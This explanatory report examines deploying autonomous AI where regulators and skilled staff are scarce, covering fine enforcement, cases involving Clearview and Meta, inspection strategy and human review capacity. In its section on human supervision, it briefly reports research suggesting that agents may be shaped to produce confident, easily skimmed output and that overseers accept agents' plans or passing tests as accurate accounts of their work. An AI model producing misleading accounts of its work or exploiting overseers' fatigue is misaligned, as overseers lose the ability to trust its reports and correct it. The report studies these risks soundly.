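# Deploying Autonomous AI Where Regulators and Skilled Operators Are Scarce

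## What thin capacity is, and why autonomy makes it matter more

Autonomous AI takes decisions or actions without a person approving each one. Governments and firms in many low- and middle-income countries are adopting it, often where the regulator has little money and few people could check, override or repair the system. People usually call this shortage a lack of capacity. Capacity covers both the state's ability to enforce rules on AI and the ability of whoever uses a system to run it properly.

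AI has spread quickly. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), on AI in developing economies, estimates that the steam engine took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries and the internet about 20, whereas middle-income countries produced half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. The comparison slightly overstates AI's speed, since "middle-income" includes India and Brazil. Even so, training inspectors and engineers takes longer than six months in any country.

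### From a classifier to an agent

Autonomous AI ranges from narrow classifiers to AI agents. A narrow classifier sorts inputs into categories. It might label a chest X-ray "suspected tuberculosis" or "clear", or a welfare file "eligible" or "not eligible". It becomes autonomous when the deployer (the organisation that uses the system, as distinct from the developer that built it) lets its output take effect without human review, so that "not eligible" automatically stops a payment. An AI agent pursues a goal over several steps by using software tools, accounts or devices. An agent assigned to clear a backlog of claims might look up each applicant in the civil registry, write to those whose papers are missing, decide the claims and order the payments.

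In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) rate what a system can do separately from what its owner allows it to do. They work at ExxonMobil and wrote the scheme for a large company. They place pattern-recognition models at the lowest level of capability and cap their permitted autonomy at the lowest level too, where software acts only when a person calls it. That suits a firm where an engineer calls the model, but it suits a benefits agency less well, because another program there can call a classifier a million times overnight and act on every result. Payments can then stop without a person's involvement, so for the recipients even a crude classifier is as autonomous as any agent.

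People in the field say a person is in the loop if they approve each action, on the loop if they watch the system run and can step in, and out of the loop if they take no part while it runs. The same X-ray classifier can be used in all three ways. A nurse can confirm every result before the patient hears it, the nurse can scan the list of results and pull out the odd ones, or the software can book the follow-up test itself.

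Zheng and colleagues use a finer scale. Under "hands on" and "instructions on", the person still carries out the work or makes the decision. Under "eyes on", the system acts and a supervisor approves its steps or can undo them, so this level includes both in-the-loop and on-the-loop oversight. Under "mind on", people set goals and limits beforehand and then handle only exceptions. Under "mind off", they write a policy and then stop supervising. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay at "eyes on" or below, which assumes that the organisation has people to supervise the system.

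### Two kinds of capacity

Regulatory capacity is a state's ability to make rules, detect breaches, investigate them and enforce sanctions. Operational capacity is the people, data, power, connectivity and maintenance needed to run a system, notice its faults and work without it. Planners most easily forget the need to work without the system. An office whose clerks have left, or no longer remember the manual procedure, cannot in practice switch the system off.

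The World Bank argues that before a system goes live, governments need someone who can turn users' needs into technical requirements, someone who can judge the outputs, and enough technical knowledge to see how the model, the data and the interface connect. They rarely need researchers who can build frontier models. Rigid job grades, slow recruitment and compressed pay scales keep even the people they do need out of many civil services.

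A country can have one capacity without the other. *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce* (Chowdhury and Das, 2026) reports that Indonesia rolled out facial recognition for its police in 2024 with people to run the cameras but no legal framework for their use. Its operational capacity had gaps too, since intruders breached the National Data Centre that year. The Philippines had the reverse problem. In January 2026, the World Bank recounts, its technology department used a 2012 cybercrime law to block Grok, the AI assistant of the American company xAI, because of the assistant's link to sexually explicit content made without consent. The department could cut off access, but it had to wait for a repair that only xAI could make. It lifted the block five days later, after xAI had added safeguards.

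### What changes when nobody approves each case

Autonomous software makes errors faster than human clerks do, and a faulty rule produces the same error every time. If a ministry pays a benefit to a million people and an overnight classifier run wrongly marks one in a hundred as ineligible, 10,000 people have lost their payment by morning. Ten caseworkers who can each re-examine 20 files a day would need 50 working days to correct this, assuming they were told on the first morning. Human clerks with the same error rate would eventually make as many mistakes, but they would make them over months and in different ways, so early complaints might prevent later mistakes.

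Speed also reduces human review of each case. An AI tool at Brazil's Supreme Federal Court, one of the World Bank's examples, takes five seconds to answer a question about an appeal, where a civil servant used to take 40 minutes. If a civil servant rechecked every answer at the old pace, the court would save no labour. Any deployer who buys such a tool to save labour can therefore, in practice, check only a sample of its answers or none at all.

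Shared digital systems for identity, payments and data exchange also let AI act with less human involvement. The World Bank notes that, with them, an AI system can verify a citizen's identity, check eligibility across several registers and trigger the payment, rather than make a recommendation for a civil servant to carry out by hand. The bank counts this as a gain, and for most recipients it probably is one. But it also removes the civil servant, who may have been the last person able to notice that a file looked wrong.

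What replaces that official is mostly work done before the system runs. Zheng and colleagues write that as permitted autonomy rises, getting things right depends less on supervising the run and more on designing goals and limits beforehand, and failures come increasingly from bad specifications and then from gaps in governance. They add that failures become harder to contain and reverse. This is a problem for a country short of specialists, because autonomy reduces the need for people who can read a file and see that something is wrong, whom most administrations have, and increases the need for people who can specify, test and monitor software, whom many lack.

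A system that is accurate at launch may become less accurate as the data, rules and conditions around it change, so somebody has to keep measuring and adjusting it. If the only people who can do this work for a foreign vendor, a fault can last until the vendor gets to it. How much harm the fault does in the meantime depends on whether anyone can undo the system's actions. Zheng and colleagues contrast a coding agent, whose changes a programmer can roll back, with an agent that sends commands to a chemical plant. A benefit payment stopped by mistake falls between the two, because the state can pay the money later but can't undo the months the recipient spent without it.

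There is also a serious argument that scarcity is the best reason to want autonomy. The World Bank holds that evaluators should compare an AI tool with the best available human or technical alternative, not with perfection. For a clinic with no radiologist, the alternative may be that nobody reads the X-ray. This is a good argument for deploying the tool, but someone still has to notice when its accuracy slips, and a clinic with no radiologist is badly placed to do so.

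### How large the gap is

The most direct measurement of thin capacity concerns data protection, the area of law close to AI that developing countries have regulated most. The World Bank's *Global Regulations, Institutional Development, and Market Authorities Perspective Toolkit* (GRIDMAP, 2025) compares a country's practice with a "minimum package" for legal framework, institutional arrangements, and implementation and enforcement. The first wave, in 2025, covered 53 economies, most in Europe and Central Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean, and sub-Saharan Africa. The World Bank reports that many have robust data-protection law on paper, but that every income group, including the richest, falls below the minimum on implementation and enforcement.

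Regulators filled in the GRIDMAP survey themselves, and it underrepresents South and East Asia, where a large share of the people in question live. It is decent evidence that enforcement lags behind the law, but weaker evidence of how large the gap is.

Lack of money is one reason. The World Bank reports how data protection authorities, the public bodies that enforce a country's law on personal data, responded when asked whether they had enough budget to handle complaints, investigate, hire and train. In low-income countries, 43 percent strongly disagreed that they did, compared with 15 percent in high-income countries. Public bodies rarely say they have plenty of money, so the percentages alone mean little. The difference between them is more informative because both groups have much the same incentive to claim a shortage.

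In a World Bank survey, 80 percent of low- and lower-middle-income countries reported having either no way of evaluating how well their government's AI performs or only a basic one. A basic evaluation monitors whether the project is on track and counts how often people use it. A government can do both well and never learn that the system is wrong. More than half of these countries had no way of evaluating performance at all. The sample is only 24 countries, so 80 percent is about 19 governments. The bank sent the survey to 129 economies, and 57 completed the core part. The true share may well be higher, because a ministry with nobody to spare for a questionnaire is unlikely to be running careful evaluations. Only 17 percent of the lower-income governments in the survey had formal guidelines for their staff's use of generative AI.

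*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest count of rules. Its researchers looked for laws, policies and government action on AI in 135 countries between November 2023 and September 2025. In the "Global South" (developing economies, on a United Nations classification), national frameworks covered an average of 4.7 of the index's topics, up from 2.5 in the first edition. But 78 percent of that coverage was non-binding, against 42 percent in the "Global North". The researchers found evidence of implementation in 55 percent of cases worldwide and 45 percent in the South. The South's average score was 27 out of 100, and the North's was 55. Because the researchers relied on public evidence, they will have missed some government work that ministries never publish.

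In a foreword to the index, Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, questions whether these numbers measure capacity. He calls a "capacity deficit" the reflexive explanation and a poor one, and argues that governments in the South lack bargaining power over technologies they depend on and cannot replace. His argument has some merit. According to the World Bank, when a Nigerian tribunal upheld a $220 million fine against Meta in 2025, the company said it might leave the country, and better-trained inspectors would not have changed that. But regulatory capacity as defined above includes the ability to enforce sanctions, so Dhar's point is better read as a reason to look beyond staff and budgets than as a rival explanation. It does count against the idea that training courses will close the gap.

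### Rich countries fall short too

Dhar also observes that the European Union's AI Act accounts for roughly two-thirds of the enforceable protections that countries have added since the index's first edition. Enforcement of the Act has started slowly. Each of the 27 member states had to name two authorities by 2 August 2025: a market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems already on sale and can fine their makers, and a notifying authority, which approves the bodies that test high-risk systems beforehand. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) reports that the Commission's list of national contact points had eight entries in March 2026. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* marks three of those eight as still awaiting a national decision. By 17 June, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, nine states had designated both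 authorities, 12 had partly done so and six had named neither.

The picture has improved since, though sources disagree on how much. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) mapped 72 bodies across 30 European countries by September and marked only Bulgaria and Iceland as undefined. It lists Austria's telecoms regulator, which hosts an AI help desk, as the country's central authority. Five weeks earlier, Austria's Green party (Grüne, 2026) had complained that the country still had no authority after a year of quarrels over who should be in charge. The Greens are in opposition and had a political motive to say so, but the Future of Life Institute's June entry for Austria supports their claim.

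Late paperwork is weak evidence of thin capacity. Germany had already picked its regulator, the Federal Network Agency, and was waiting for parliament to pass the bill. Better evidence comes from what regulators in rich countries can do once they exist. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* report that the AI safety unit of the EU's AI Office has only about 40 people. Italy's data protection regulator fined the facial-recognition company Clearview AI €20 million, but the World Bank reports that the fine remains unenforced and the company has yet to delete the data. The bank also cites an Alan Turing Institute study which found that British regulators of health, finance, competition and communications all lacked AI-specific knowledge and skills.

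Capacity is a matter of degree, and it varies within a country at least as much as the national averages suggest. Two-thirds of the countries on Cabas Arráiz's map spread AI oversight over existing sector regulators. Finland, for example, uses its energy, transport and medicines agencies. An AI product there is checked by whatever inspectors its sector already had, and a medicines agency has probably had more practice at testing products than most other regulators.

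The unevenness is sharper where money is short. Chowdhury and Das, who spent a decade in Bangladesh's civil service, note that Rwanda raised internet penetration from 26 percent in 2020 to 62 percent in 2024 but has yet to open the Responsible AI Office planned in its 2023 policy. That policy needs an estimated $76.5 million over five years, and the government had raised $1.2 million by 2023. Bangladesh's new AI policy proposes seven regulatory bodies, which looks much like isomorphic mimicry, the copying of another country's institutions in form without the ability to do their work. Chowdhury and Das estimate that one of these bodies, a National Data Governance Authority, will start with about a dozen officials on loan from the government's technology division, most of whom have no background in machine learning.

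## How enforcement works, and where it breaks when inspectors are few

No regulator checks every firm it oversees, and a dozen officials could not check every AI system in Bangladesh. Regulators inspect a few firms and rely on the threat of a fine to make the rest comply. For this threat to work, someone has to detect a breach, investigate it well enough to prove it, decide on a sanction that survives appeal, and then collect the money or make the firm change its conduct.

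The economist Gary Becker set out the reasoning in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), where he treats offenders as people who weigh what they gain from an offence against the penalty they can expect. In its simplest form, a firm complies when

*C* < *p* × *F*

Here *C* is the cost of complying, *F* is the fine and *p* is the chance that a firm in breach ends up paying it. That chance is the product of the chances at each stage, counting at each stage only the cases that survived the one before:

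*p* = *p*(detect) × *p*(investigate) × *p*(decide) × *p*(collect)

### What a million-dollar fine weighs

Suppose a lender's credit-scoring model breaks a rule that carries a $1 million fine. The regulator has a 20 percent chance of noticing, then a 50 percent chance of building a case, a 50 percent chance of winning it and a 40 percent chance of getting paid. The lender's chance of paying the fine is therefore 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.02, which makes the expected fine $20,000. If repairing the model costs $50,000, the lender saves money by not repairing it.

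Parliament could raise the expected penalty to $50,000 by increasing the fine to $2.5 million. The regulator could get the same result by raising the chance of detection from 0.2 to 0.5, or by collecting every fine it wins. Perfect investigations would only double the expected penalty to $40,000, which is not enough. Because the weakest stage has the most room for improvement, there is reason to identify it before spending money on any stage.

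Raising the fine needs no inspectors, but a larger fine tends to lower the chances it is multiplied by. The firm hires better lawyers and appeals for longer, and a small firm may go bankrupt before paying. If the $2.5 million fine cuts the chance of collection from 0.4 to 0.16, the expected penalty is back at $20,000. Delay also weakens the deterrent, because a firm that discounts future costs at 10 percent a year and can put off payment for five years treats that $20,000 as about $12,400 today. If the chance at any stage is zero, the expected penalty is zero whatever the fine.

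Autonomous AI probably lowers several of these chances. Applicants turned down by software rarely see the rule behind the decision, so fewer of them complain. Investigators need the system's logs, which the developer may keep abroad, and someone who can read them. The company with the money may own nothing in the country, which could make a fine hard to collect. But software repeats its errors exactly, so a regulator that obtains the logs may be able to prove many breaches at once.

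The formula leaves out several things that affect whether firms comply. Some firms obey the law because it is the law, and others break it without knowing. Managers worry about their reputation. A regulator can also order a firm to stop doing something, which may cost the firm far more than the accompanying fine.

### Fines that nobody collects

Italy's enforcement against Clearview AI failed only at collection. The regulator detected the breach, investigated it and fined the company in 2022. Regulators in Greece, France and the Netherlands also fined Clearview, bringing the total to roughly €100 million. The company had paid none of it by April 2025, according to *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by the Greek newsroom Solomon with an Italian partner.

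Clearview appears to have no offices, assets or legal representative in the EU, and no treaty lets EU countries enforce such fines in the United States. Greece sent its decision to its consulate in New York, but nobody from the company came to collect it. Italy also tried its consulate and got no reply, and the state's lawyers then recommended hiring an American law firm. Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI* reports that the regulator then sought help from the US Federal Trade Commission, hoping that an American judge could order Clearview to comply once it had formally received notice. Greek officials told Solomon that they had imposed the maximum fine for its symbolic value and never expected to collect the money.

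These are established European regulators, and more inspectors would not have helped them much, because Clearview had nothing within their reach. Some have since looked for people they can reach. The Dutch regulator warned organisations in the Netherlands that they could face heavy penalties for using Clearview, and began examining whether the company's directors are personally liable. CADE's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping* reports that Noyb, an Austrian digital-rights group, filed a criminal complaint in Austria. According to CADE, Clearview has appealed only in the United Kingdom. It was still fighting that case in October 2026, and *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports its argument that an order to delete data could end its business. If that is true, the order is a much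 bigger threat than the fine.

A local office makes it possible to collect fines from a foreign company, but not quickly. Ireland regulates many American technology companies because they have their European headquarters there. Its data protection authority has levied about €4.5 billion in fines, of which companies have paid barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). A court has to confirm each fine before it falls due, so companies may still pay much of the rest, but they have had the use of the money for years.

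### Nigeria and Meta

Nigeria's regulators had a different difficulty with Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta does a lot of business in Nigeria, and three regulators there fined it a total of about $290 million.

The Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (FCCPC) imposed the largest fine, $220 million against Meta, in July 2024. The FCCPC (2025) says that it investigated for 38 months jointly with the data protection commission, and that a tribunal upheld the fine and nearly all of its findings in April 2025. This case shows that the FCCPC does enforce the law. Dawn's *Facebook could be shut in Nigeria, Meta warns* (2025) reports that Meta then warned in court papers that the risk of enforcement might force it to close Facebook and Instagram to Nigerians. The FCCPC called this a pressure tactic and pointed out that Meta had faced sanctions for similar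 breaches in Texas, India, South Korea, France and Australia without threatening to leave any of them.

The shutdown threat may have been a bluff. Rotimi Ogunyemi, a Lagos technology lawyer interviewed in African Business' *Meta's Nigerian future in doubt after $280m fines* (2025), thought so because Nigeria is Meta's largest African market. But more than 51 million Nigerians use Facebook, and many small traders depend on it for customers, so a government has to take even an unlikely shutdown seriously. The US government also applied pressure in February 2025, when a White House memorandum directed agencies to develop tariffs and other responses to foreign regulation of American companies.

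The $220 million case was still open in September 2026, more than two years after the original order, and Meta was negotiating an out-of-court settlement, according to Africa Intelligence's *Meta seeks settlement with Abuja following $220m fine* (2026).

The data protection commission's separate case against Meta ended badly for the regulator. After a 17-month investigation, the commission fined Meta $32.8 million in February 2025 and ordered it to obtain specific consent for targeted advertising and to stop sending Nigerians' data abroad without approval. Meta sued, and in October 2025 the commission dropped the fine and set aside all its orders, according to allAfrica's *Inside Nigeria's Deal to Write Off $32.8 Million Fine Against Meta*, which draws on a copy of the settlement obtained by the newspaper Premium Times. Meta admitted nothing, paid the commission's lawyers and promised its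 "best endeavours" to improve its safeguards, in line with duties that Nigerian law already imposed on it. allAfrica links the shutdown threat to this case, while Dawn links it to the $220 million one. If allAfrica is right, Meta may have been more anxious to avoid the orders than the fine.

A spokesperson for the commission defended the deal as remediation, saying the commission wanted to correct breaches without damaging businesses, and cited awareness campaigns that Meta had run with it. allAfrica's *NDPC, Meta Launch 2-Year Data Protection Initiative After Regulatory Settlement* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the commission launched a two-year programme, with Meta's support, to raise privacy awareness and build institutional capacity. A regulator short of money may well need the help, but it now has a reason to stay on good terms with a company it is supposed to police. Chowdhury and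 Das raise a similar worry about Google, which committed $2.1 million to developing Nigeria's 2025 AI strategy.

The advertising regulator's fine of 60 billion naira, about $37.5 million, failed at the decision stage. Business Hallmark's *Court voids ARCON's N60bn penalty against Facebook Nigeria* reports that a federal court struck it down in June 2026 because the regulator had exceeded its powers and denied the company a fair hearing. Better in-house lawyers might have prevented that and would cost much less than $37.5 million.

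Six private applicants, five individuals and a legal-rights group, got further than the data protection commission had. In September 2026 a Lagos judge held that Meta had used their data for targeted advertising without a lawful basis, and gave it eight weeks to file an affidavit that its Nigerian operations comply with the data protection act. The judgment came 254 days after filing (Rijo, 2026, *Meta loses Nigerian privacy suit over behavioural ads, must pay $100,000*). The damages were a thousandth of the general damages claimed, and Meta can appeal, so the money will not deter the company. Still, the applicants obtained a finding of breach and a compliance order, while the commission had just given up its own finding and order over much the same conduct.

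A regulator can do most of its work competently and still fail to make a foreign AI developer comply, because the developer's withdrawal would hurt the country more than the developer. The regulator will usually have more success with a deployer, such as a local bank, hospital or telecoms operator, which holds a licence and has assets to seize. Many countries already tend to place duties on deployers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined rules for general-purpose AI in places that host no frontier developer, among them Kenya, Nigeria and the EU. Only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. Where duties applied, they fell on deployers, purchasers, platforms and firms that a regulator already supervised.

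Schwab and colleagues consider this a gap, since rules about how people use a system tend to take effect only after someone has suffered harm. They are right, but a duty on a foreign developer achieves little if nobody can enforce it. A more awkward problem is that the deployer is often the government. A fine on a ministry only moves public money from one account to another, so the regulator needs the power to stop the ministry's system.

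### Bodies on paper

*Building State Capability* (Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock, 2017) offers two ideas about why new institutions fail. The first, isomorphic mimicry, means copying an institution's form but not its function. Governments do this because donors, investors and other governments can see a new law or agency at once, but take years to find out whether the agency does anything. The second, premature load-bearing, means giving a young organisation more work than it can handle. Its staff cannot follow the official procedures, so they improvise or pretend, and the organisation may end up weaker than if it had started with an easier job.

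Bangladesh fits both descriptions fairly well. Besides its seven proposed bodies, its 2026 policy calls for mandatory impact assessments of high-risk AI and an oversight committee with quasi-judicial powers. Chowdhury and Das note that the policy reads like an EU document and that Bangladesh's major government databases cannot exchange data. Suppose a dozen officials have to review the impact assessments, and each review takes two of them two weeks. They could finish about 150 a year, with no time left to look for deployers who never filed one. Firms would then run less risk by not filing than by reporting honestly.

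But every new agency starts out nearly empty, and Bangladesh's policy was only a few months old when Chowdhury and Das wrote about it, so mimicry there is a prediction. Older plans in other countries give it some support. Indonesia's 2020 strategy called for an AI Ethics Council, which did not exist in April 2026. Ghana launched a strategy in October 2023 that promised a Responsible AI Office, but the cabinet did not approve the strategy until February 2026, and there was still no office.

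Rwanda is a less clear case. The government approved the policy in 2023 and by that year had raised under 2 percent of the money needed, though it may have raised more since. Three years after approval, its Responsible AI Office had still not opened. The policy concentrates on a few practical problems, such as access to health care, farm productivity and rural services, and the government has invested in internet access. This looks more like a sensible plan without money than a copied one. Premature load-bearing is at most a risk for later, because an office that hasn't opened can't be overloaded. The difference between Rwanda and Bangladesh matters to anyone deciding whether to help, because more money might get Rwanda's office working, whereas Bangladesh would probably do better to merge most of its seven bodies first.

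### Simple rules or inspectors' judgement

A regulator with money for 50 inspections a year must choose what to check. Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer, in *A Reason for Quantity Regulation* (2001), argue that a crude rule can work better than a more precise one when enforcement is costly, because breaches of the crude rule are easier to see. An official can tell from the street whether a shop is open on a Sunday, but would have to measure the nuisance the shop causes in order to tax it accordingly.

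A crude rule for AI might require a named official to sign the decision before a system stops a benefit payment, or ban anyone from running a high-risk system that isn't on a public register. A clerk could check compliance with either rule. A rule that systems must be fair, or subject to appropriate oversight, covers more of what people care about, but someone with statistical training has to judge each case, and the firm will hire its own expert to dispute the judgment.

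Crude rules restrict harmless systems along with dangerous ones, and firms learn to comply only on paper, for instance by having an official sign 500 decisions a day without reading them. Such rules can also provoke opposition. In 2024, India's technology ministry issued an advisory that required companies to get government approval before launching new AI tools, a very easy rule to check. The Tony Blair Institute's *How Leaders in the Global South Can Devise AI Regulation* (2025) reports that the ministry withdrew the requirement after industry objected.

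The other decision is whom to inspect. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an unusually good experiment on this, run with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The sample was 960 industrial plants, according to J-PAL's summary. The regulator doubled the rate of inspection for plants in the treatment group and assigned the extra visits at random. The other plants received only the usual visits, most of which went where inspectors thought best. People who distrust inspectors might expect random assignment to work well, because it takes away an inspector's freedom to favour friends or harass firms that refuse to pay bribes.

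Compliance rose only slightly. To understand why, Duflo and colleagues modelled how the regulator and the plants respond to each other. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year, while the plants it expected to be dirtiest might get ten visits. In simulations, inspections that the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

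An earlier version of the study, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014), helps to explain the difference. They used data on 10,000 interactions between plants and the regulator to estimate that the costs of regulation fell mostly on extreme polluters. A typical inspection in the treatment group therefore cost a plant about half as much as one in the control group. The extra visits raised the formula's chance of detection mainly for plants that the regulator was unlikely to punish anyway, and doubling visits changes almost nothing for a plant whose chance of a sanction is close to zero.

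The threefold difference deserves less confidence than the small rise in compliance, because it comes from a model rather than an experiment. Both results concern one regulator in one state. If the ratio held elsewhere, an agency that has trouble hiring ten inspectors would achieve about as much by letting those ten choose their own targets as by sending out thirty at random.

An AI regulator would not have this advantage at first. Gujarat's inspectors had some idea which plants were dirty because they had dealt with them before. A new AI office would have no such history, and bias in a credit model is harder to see than smoke. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. AI regulators may therefore gain more at first from cheap sources of information than from extra inspectors. These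 sources could include a register of deployed systems, a complaints line, or a duty on deployers to report how many people their software refuses each month.

An office that can carry out 50 inspections might spend 40 on systems that draw many complaints or that stop payments without review, and pick the other ten at random. The random visits would catch few serious offenders, but they would help find problems that go unreported, particularly among people who do not know that software decided their case. This split is a guess, and the office should choose more of its targets and pick fewer at random as it learns.

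Simple rules and inspectors' judgement are therefore more compatible than the dispute suggests. A regulator can define breaches clearly enough for a clerk to recognise them and still let experienced staff decide where to look. The remaining dispute is over how much freedom inspectors should have over punishment. Gujarat's regulator in effect let moderate polluters off, which may have been a good use of its time, but the same freedom lets an inspector take bribes in exchange for leniency.

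### Whether to legislate before anyone can enforce

The case for legislating early is that AI is already harming people. Although Chowdhury and Das criticize the plans, they say developing countries should not wait. They cite biased credit decisions, deepfakes used against women and facial recognition used without legal authority. The Tony Blair Institute also argues that inaction adds to the risks and entrenches inequality, and that businesses need some certainty about the rules.

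The Lagos judgment offers a more practical argument for having a law even where the regulator is weak. The six applicants could rely on Nigeria's constitution and its 2023 data protection act even though the commission responsible for the act had withdrawn its own orders. Without the act, their case would have been weaker. Anyone with a lawyer can use such a law now, and it will still be there when the regulator has more staff or a bolder director.

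An unenforced law can itself do harm. Chowdhury and Das point out that citizens may believe they are protected when they are not, and investors may wrongly believe that a regulator exists. Firms that have seen a regulator fail to act also lower their estimate of *p* for every other rule it administers, and the regulator may need to bring several expensive cases to change their minds. Private lawsuits help only people who know they have been harmed and can afford to sue, which rules out many recipients of public benefits.

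Chowdhury and Das recommend starting with government data that agencies can share, one well-funded regulator with real authority, training for civil servants before AI goes into use, and a focus on two or three sectors. This is sound advice, but poor countries have trouble creating well-funded regulators, and shared databases can take many years to build. A government could still legislate at once if it kept the first law short. The law could require deployers to register their systems, tell people when software has decided their case, and keep logs. It could also let courts and existing sector regulators suspend a system. The government could delay mandatory impact assessments until it has staff to review them.

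## Human supervision when skilled operators are scarce

Inspectors will never visit most AI systems, so catching their mistakes day to day falls to the deployer's own staff. A shortage of specialists makes autonomous AI attractive, but it can also leave nobody to supervise it, as in the clinic with no radiologist. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the OECD's mostly rich member countries.

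The dilemma would be milder if checking took much less of a skilled operator's time than doing the work. A radiologist who can check 50 machine-read X-rays in the time it takes to read five from scratch does the work of ten. How much this helps depends on how long a proper check takes, how long people stay alert while checking, and whether something other than a specialist, such as a laboratory test, can do part of the checking.

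### What a supervisor needs

A supervisor needs time to look at the case, the competence to judge it, the information behind the system's decision, and the authority to overrule it. A benefits clerk who knows the rules and has ten minutes for each file still can't catch a wrong income figure if the screen shows only "not eligible". Seeing the figure doesn't help if overruling the software takes a manager's signature, or if the office rewards staff for closing files quickly. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend dropping such targets and not giving approval power to anyone who gains from the approval.

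The staff time needed for human review is easy to calculate. Suppose software decides 10,000 benefit applications a day and a proper check takes five minutes. Checking them all takes about 833 hours. A reviewer who spends six hours a day on files can check 72, so the agency needs about 139 reviewers. With three, it can check 216 decisions a day, or about 2 percent. If the agency orders those three to approve all 10,000 anyway, they have about six and a half seconds for each, and their approval is little evidence that anyone checked the decision properly.

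The number of reviewers needed depends on the assumption that each check takes five minutes. One-minute checks would need only 28 reviewers. The agency could also check only the decisions most likely to hurt someone. If the software refuses 15 percent of applicants, 21 reviewers could spend five minutes on every refusal, but nobody would then notice payments to people who aren't entitled to them. The software could instead send reviewers only the cases in which it is least confident. This saves the most time, but reviewers won't see the mistakes it makes with high confidence. Three reviewers who check a random 2 percent of decisions can estimate how often the software errs, but about 98 percent of its mistakes will go uncorrected.

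Because wages are low, a poor country may find it easier than a rich one to pay 139 clerks to check whether a birth date or an income figure matches the register, but it cannot hire 139 extra radiologists. Human review of every case is therefore more realistic for simple administrative decisions than for medical ones, provided that the agency budgets for the clerks' wages instead of counting them as savings from the AI system.

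### Attention and skill

The arithmetic holds only if the 72nd file of the day gets as much attention as the first. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that the more a system does by itself, the less its operators practise the work and follow what is going on, so they are least prepared when the system fails. She called this an irony of automation. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same thing happens to people who oversee AI agents.

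An agent may ask for permission dozens of times in a session, mostly for harmless actions, and the person approving the requests gradually stops reading them. This is called approval fatigue. The agent also produces plans, messages and tool commands faster than anyone can read them, so the overseer loses track of what it has already done and can't judge the next step. People also tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, especially when they see it before forming their own view. Over months, experienced staff get out of practice, and new staff may never learn the work well enough to check what the agent does.

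Mitchell and colleagues also worry, more speculatively, that tired overseers could skew how later agents are trained. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well, and may train later versions on it. If tired overseers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will favour agents that produce such output.

Their position paper draws much of its evidence from older kinds of automation, chatbots, and developers' accounts of their own boredom. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) studied agents directly in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewing 17 experienced software developers in the summer of 2025 about how they supervised coding agents. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never looked at its reasoning unprompted. When they reviewed the finished code, many took the agent's plan as a faithful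 account of what it had done, or took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They found the code harder to review than their own because they hadn't written it, and they had to review it all again each time the agent fixed something.

Some developers adjusted their supervision to how the code would be used. One read and approved every line that went into a larger product, while others let agents run freely on prototypes that nobody would rely on. Several prepared before the run by listing files the agent must never delete or by splitting the job into pieces small enough to test. These precautions are sensible, but they require an engineer who can foresee what might go wrong.

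Twelve of the 17 interviewees work at Microsoft, as the researchers do, and one interview per person can't show whether anybody's skill declined. The two papers also share an author, Samir Passi, so they are not fully independent. Together they are good evidence that even well-paid experts take shortcuts when supervising agents. It is plausible that agents also erode their overseers' skills, but the evidence for that is weaker. Agents have improved a great deal since 2025, so there are fewer errors to catch, but the remaining ones may be easier to miss because a reviewer who has approved 500 good results has little reason to expect a bad one.

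Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies, including enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular practice without the AI. These all take staff time. If each of the 139 reviewers spent one day in five deciding cases unaided, the agency would need 174 reviewers. An office with three reviewers can hardly rotate them.

Planting known errors takes less review time. A supervisor slips a few deliberately wrong decisions into the day's files and counts how many the reviewers catch. Ten planted errors would take the team 50 minutes a day in total to review, and a team that misses four of them is probably missing a good share of similar real errors. Reviewers may resent the test, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance that managers can misuse. Still, it is one of the few ways a small office can find out whether its human review works.

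### Tuberculosis software in place of a radiologist

Tuberculosis screening partly avoids the shortage of specialists because a laboratory test, rather than a specialist, checks much of the software's work. A technician takes a digital chest X-ray, and the software scores it, usually from 0 to 100, with higher scores for stronger signs of tuberculosis. The health programme chooses a threshold. People who score above it give a sputum sample, which a laboratory tests for the bacterium's genetic material. People who score below it usually go home without this test.

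The World Health Organization (WHO) recommended in 2021 that such software "may be used in place of human readers" for people aged 15 and over. The recommendation is conditional, and WHO rated the certainty of the evidence as low, but the recommendation allows the software to read X-rays with no person involved. WHO (2025) kept it unchanged in later guidelines.

WHO's *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale* explains the decision. A panel compared three products with human readers and found little difference in accuracy, since the two ranges overlapped substantially. It also noted that many clinics have no radiologist, and that the general practitioners who read X-rays there are probably less accurate than the readers in the studies. However, the software looked only for tuberculosis, while a radiologist might notice a tumour on the same image. The panel also had no data on whether the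 software could tell one lung disease from another.

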